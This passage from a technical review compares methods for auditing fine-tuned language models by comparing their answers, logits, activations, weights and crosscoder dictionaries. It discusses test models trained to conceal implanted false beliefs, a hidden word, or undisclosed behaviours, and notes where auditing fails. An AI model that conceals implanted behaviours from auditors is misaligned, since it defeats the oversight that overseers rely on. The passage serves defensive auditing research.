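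Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened it substantially, and with equal amounts no agent averaged a grade above 2. In one Llama model the false beliefs also weakened, so some of the trace was lost because the model had learned less. General chat training left little or no trace. Results on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be weak evidence of how well a method would work on a normal commercial model.

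The warning applies to dictionaries too. Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on the same families of fine-tuned models, so its success on all ten may also be partly due to unusually strong traces.

### Comparing the predictions for the next token

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's logits before and after fine-tuning. Logits are the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The method runs both versions of the model on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. Fine-tuning on cake recipes may raise the score of "cake" even in a sentence about football, though not enough for the word to appear in the model's answer.

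This method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. Some of the difficulty with mixed data therefore came from the lens, not from the trace disappearing.

A harder test used a model that researchers had trained to hold and then conceal 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. Diff Mining's top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, but Kocher and colleagues had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would still have to work out the belief.

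Kocher and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation to separate the logit changes into groups of tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group was about baking, one was about code, and a third consisted mainly of words in capitals from headings in the training documents. The separation was not perfect, as "cake" appeared in all three groups.

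### Keeping only the strongest part of the weight change

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at the ICML 2026 conference, works with the weights themselves. For each weight matrix, it subtracts the original model's values from the fine-tuned model's and splits the result by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one input direction, v, and produces one output direction, u. Its strength is σ, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. The method adds only the first term back to the original weights. Ideally, this term contains an implanted behaviour, while later terms contain the effects of training the model to conceal it. The altered model might then admit to the behaviour when asked.

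The test models came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which introduced 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. In *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a fuller account of the weight method, an investigating agent had ten guesses per model and succeeded if one was right. Its success rate was 85% to 98% for models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% for models that learned it from example conversations, which was no better than ordinary questioning.

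Sheshadri and colleagues had already found that document-trained models are easier to audit, so the high figures partly reflect the choice of test models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise argues that a test model's readability depends strongly on how it was trained.

AuditBench also suits the method because all 56 of its models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which confines the weight change to a small number of directions, and each model has only one behaviour to hide. But on a model with the 52 false beliefs about reward models, keeping one term revealed none of the beliefs, and keeping two or three terms revealed three. The explanation that behaviour and concealment lie in separate terms is also unproven.

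The ICML paper's second method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the difference between two models' next-token scores while generating text. It performed about as well and can replace the original model with a reference that has a safety prompt. *Watch the Weights* (2025) had earlier used the strongest directions of weight differences to monitor and steer fine-tuned models.

Other researchers train a language model to describe internal changes in words. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trains an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model, the oracle, to answer questions about activations. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 GPU-hours on an H100, and the oracle also works on fine-tuned versions of that model without further training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language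 Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a description of a difference can be trusted only if the translation into words is compositional, meaning that the description of a combination follows from the descriptions of its parts.

### The options side by side

| Method | Access needed | Must the models share an architecture? | Finds shared features? | Main cost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the answers | Answers | No | No | About 1,000 answers per model, and a language model to read them | Hypotheses in plain words |
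| SAE applied to the answers | Answers | No | No | The same answers, and a ready-made dictionary | Hypotheses, often about wording or format |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations | Yes, and a common origin | No | 10,000 short texts, no training | Related words and steered text |
| Diff Mining | Logits | No, but they need the same tokenizer | No | 1,000 short texts, no training | Ranked or grouped tokens |
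| Strongest part of the weight change | All weights of both models | Yes, and a common origin | No | One decomposition per matrix, and a few prompts | A model that may reveal its behaviour |
| Crosscoder | Activations | No | Yes | Training on 100 million tokens or more, then interpreting features | Features with example inputs and directions for steering |

### What a dictionary adds

The case for dictionaries is that they list many differences at once, identify the inputs that trigger each one, and work on separately trained models. The evidence for these advantages is uneven.

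The Activation Difference Lens blends all the constant changes at a position into one vector, so a dictionary is clearly better at separating them. But a language model reading answers also produces a list of separate differences, and Diff Mining can separate at least two topics. A crosscoder's list is much longer, but the audit of four models showed that most of it may be unrelated to behaviour.

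The need to find triggers is a better argument for using a dictionary. Google DeepMind planted behaviours with known triggers, such as avoiding the letter "e" whenever the prompt contains quotation marks. The agent was generally better at naming the behaviour than the trigger, though this may depend on which behaviours and triggers the team chose. A dictionary feature comes with the inputs that activate it most, which could help identify the trigger. Kassem and colleagues studied a model with a hidden word, "gold". Steering produced caution and riddles but never the word, while the texts that most strongly activated one of the features contained it. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether dictionaries identify triggers more reliably than agents do.

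Crosscoders can compare separately trained models, unlike methods that subtract activations or weights, but methods that compare the models' answers can do so too. Jiang and colleagues used answers to compare Grok-4 with nine models from other companies and laboratories, and found that Grok-4 more often clarified ambiguous questions. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their crosscoder against other crosscoders, but not against a language model reading Llama's and Qwen's answers. Qwen's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square and GPT-OSS's refusal to reproduce song lyrics both show up in ordinary answers, so an agent with good prompts might have found them too.

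Kassem and colleagues' evaluation of Delta-Crosscoder and the Activation Difference Lens is the closest thing to a direct comparison between a dictionary and a simpler internal method. The two methods had similar grades on false facts and emergent misalignment, and perfect grades on the hidden-word task. The lens did better on the model that had acquired a preference for cats. But the grading conditions differed. The lens's grades were the best its developers had reported for each task, with an agent free to question the models, whereas Delta-Crosscoder's grader saw only a few example texts and two steered answers.

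Kassem and colleagues argue that their method, Delta-Crosscoder, takes less time overall because it needs no agent. This claim is hard to accept without timings that include training. The lens averages over 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 token positions, and Delta-Crosscoder trains on about 4,000 times as many.

For comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, a dictionary looks most useful when the fine-tuning was general chat training. The lens finds almost nothing in that case, while the BatchTopK crosscoder described earlier found readable features for refusals and false statements in Gemma's chat model. These results come from separate studies, so they don't measure how much a dictionary improves on the lens for the same pair of models.

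Someone who only wants to know what a fine-tuned model learned can reasonably start by comparing its answers, logits and average activations with the original model's. Together, these comparisons take a small fraction of the computing time a crosscoder needs. A dictionary is worth training if the comparisons find nothing but there is still reason to suspect a difference, if the analyst needs a steering direction for each difference, or if the analyst also wants to know what the models have in common.

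The last of these applies to the brain-scan networks. An analyst could see without a dictionary that the adult network marked too much swelling on children's scans. But the networks' outlines alone can't show whether the adult and paediatric networks use the same internal feature to detect swelling.
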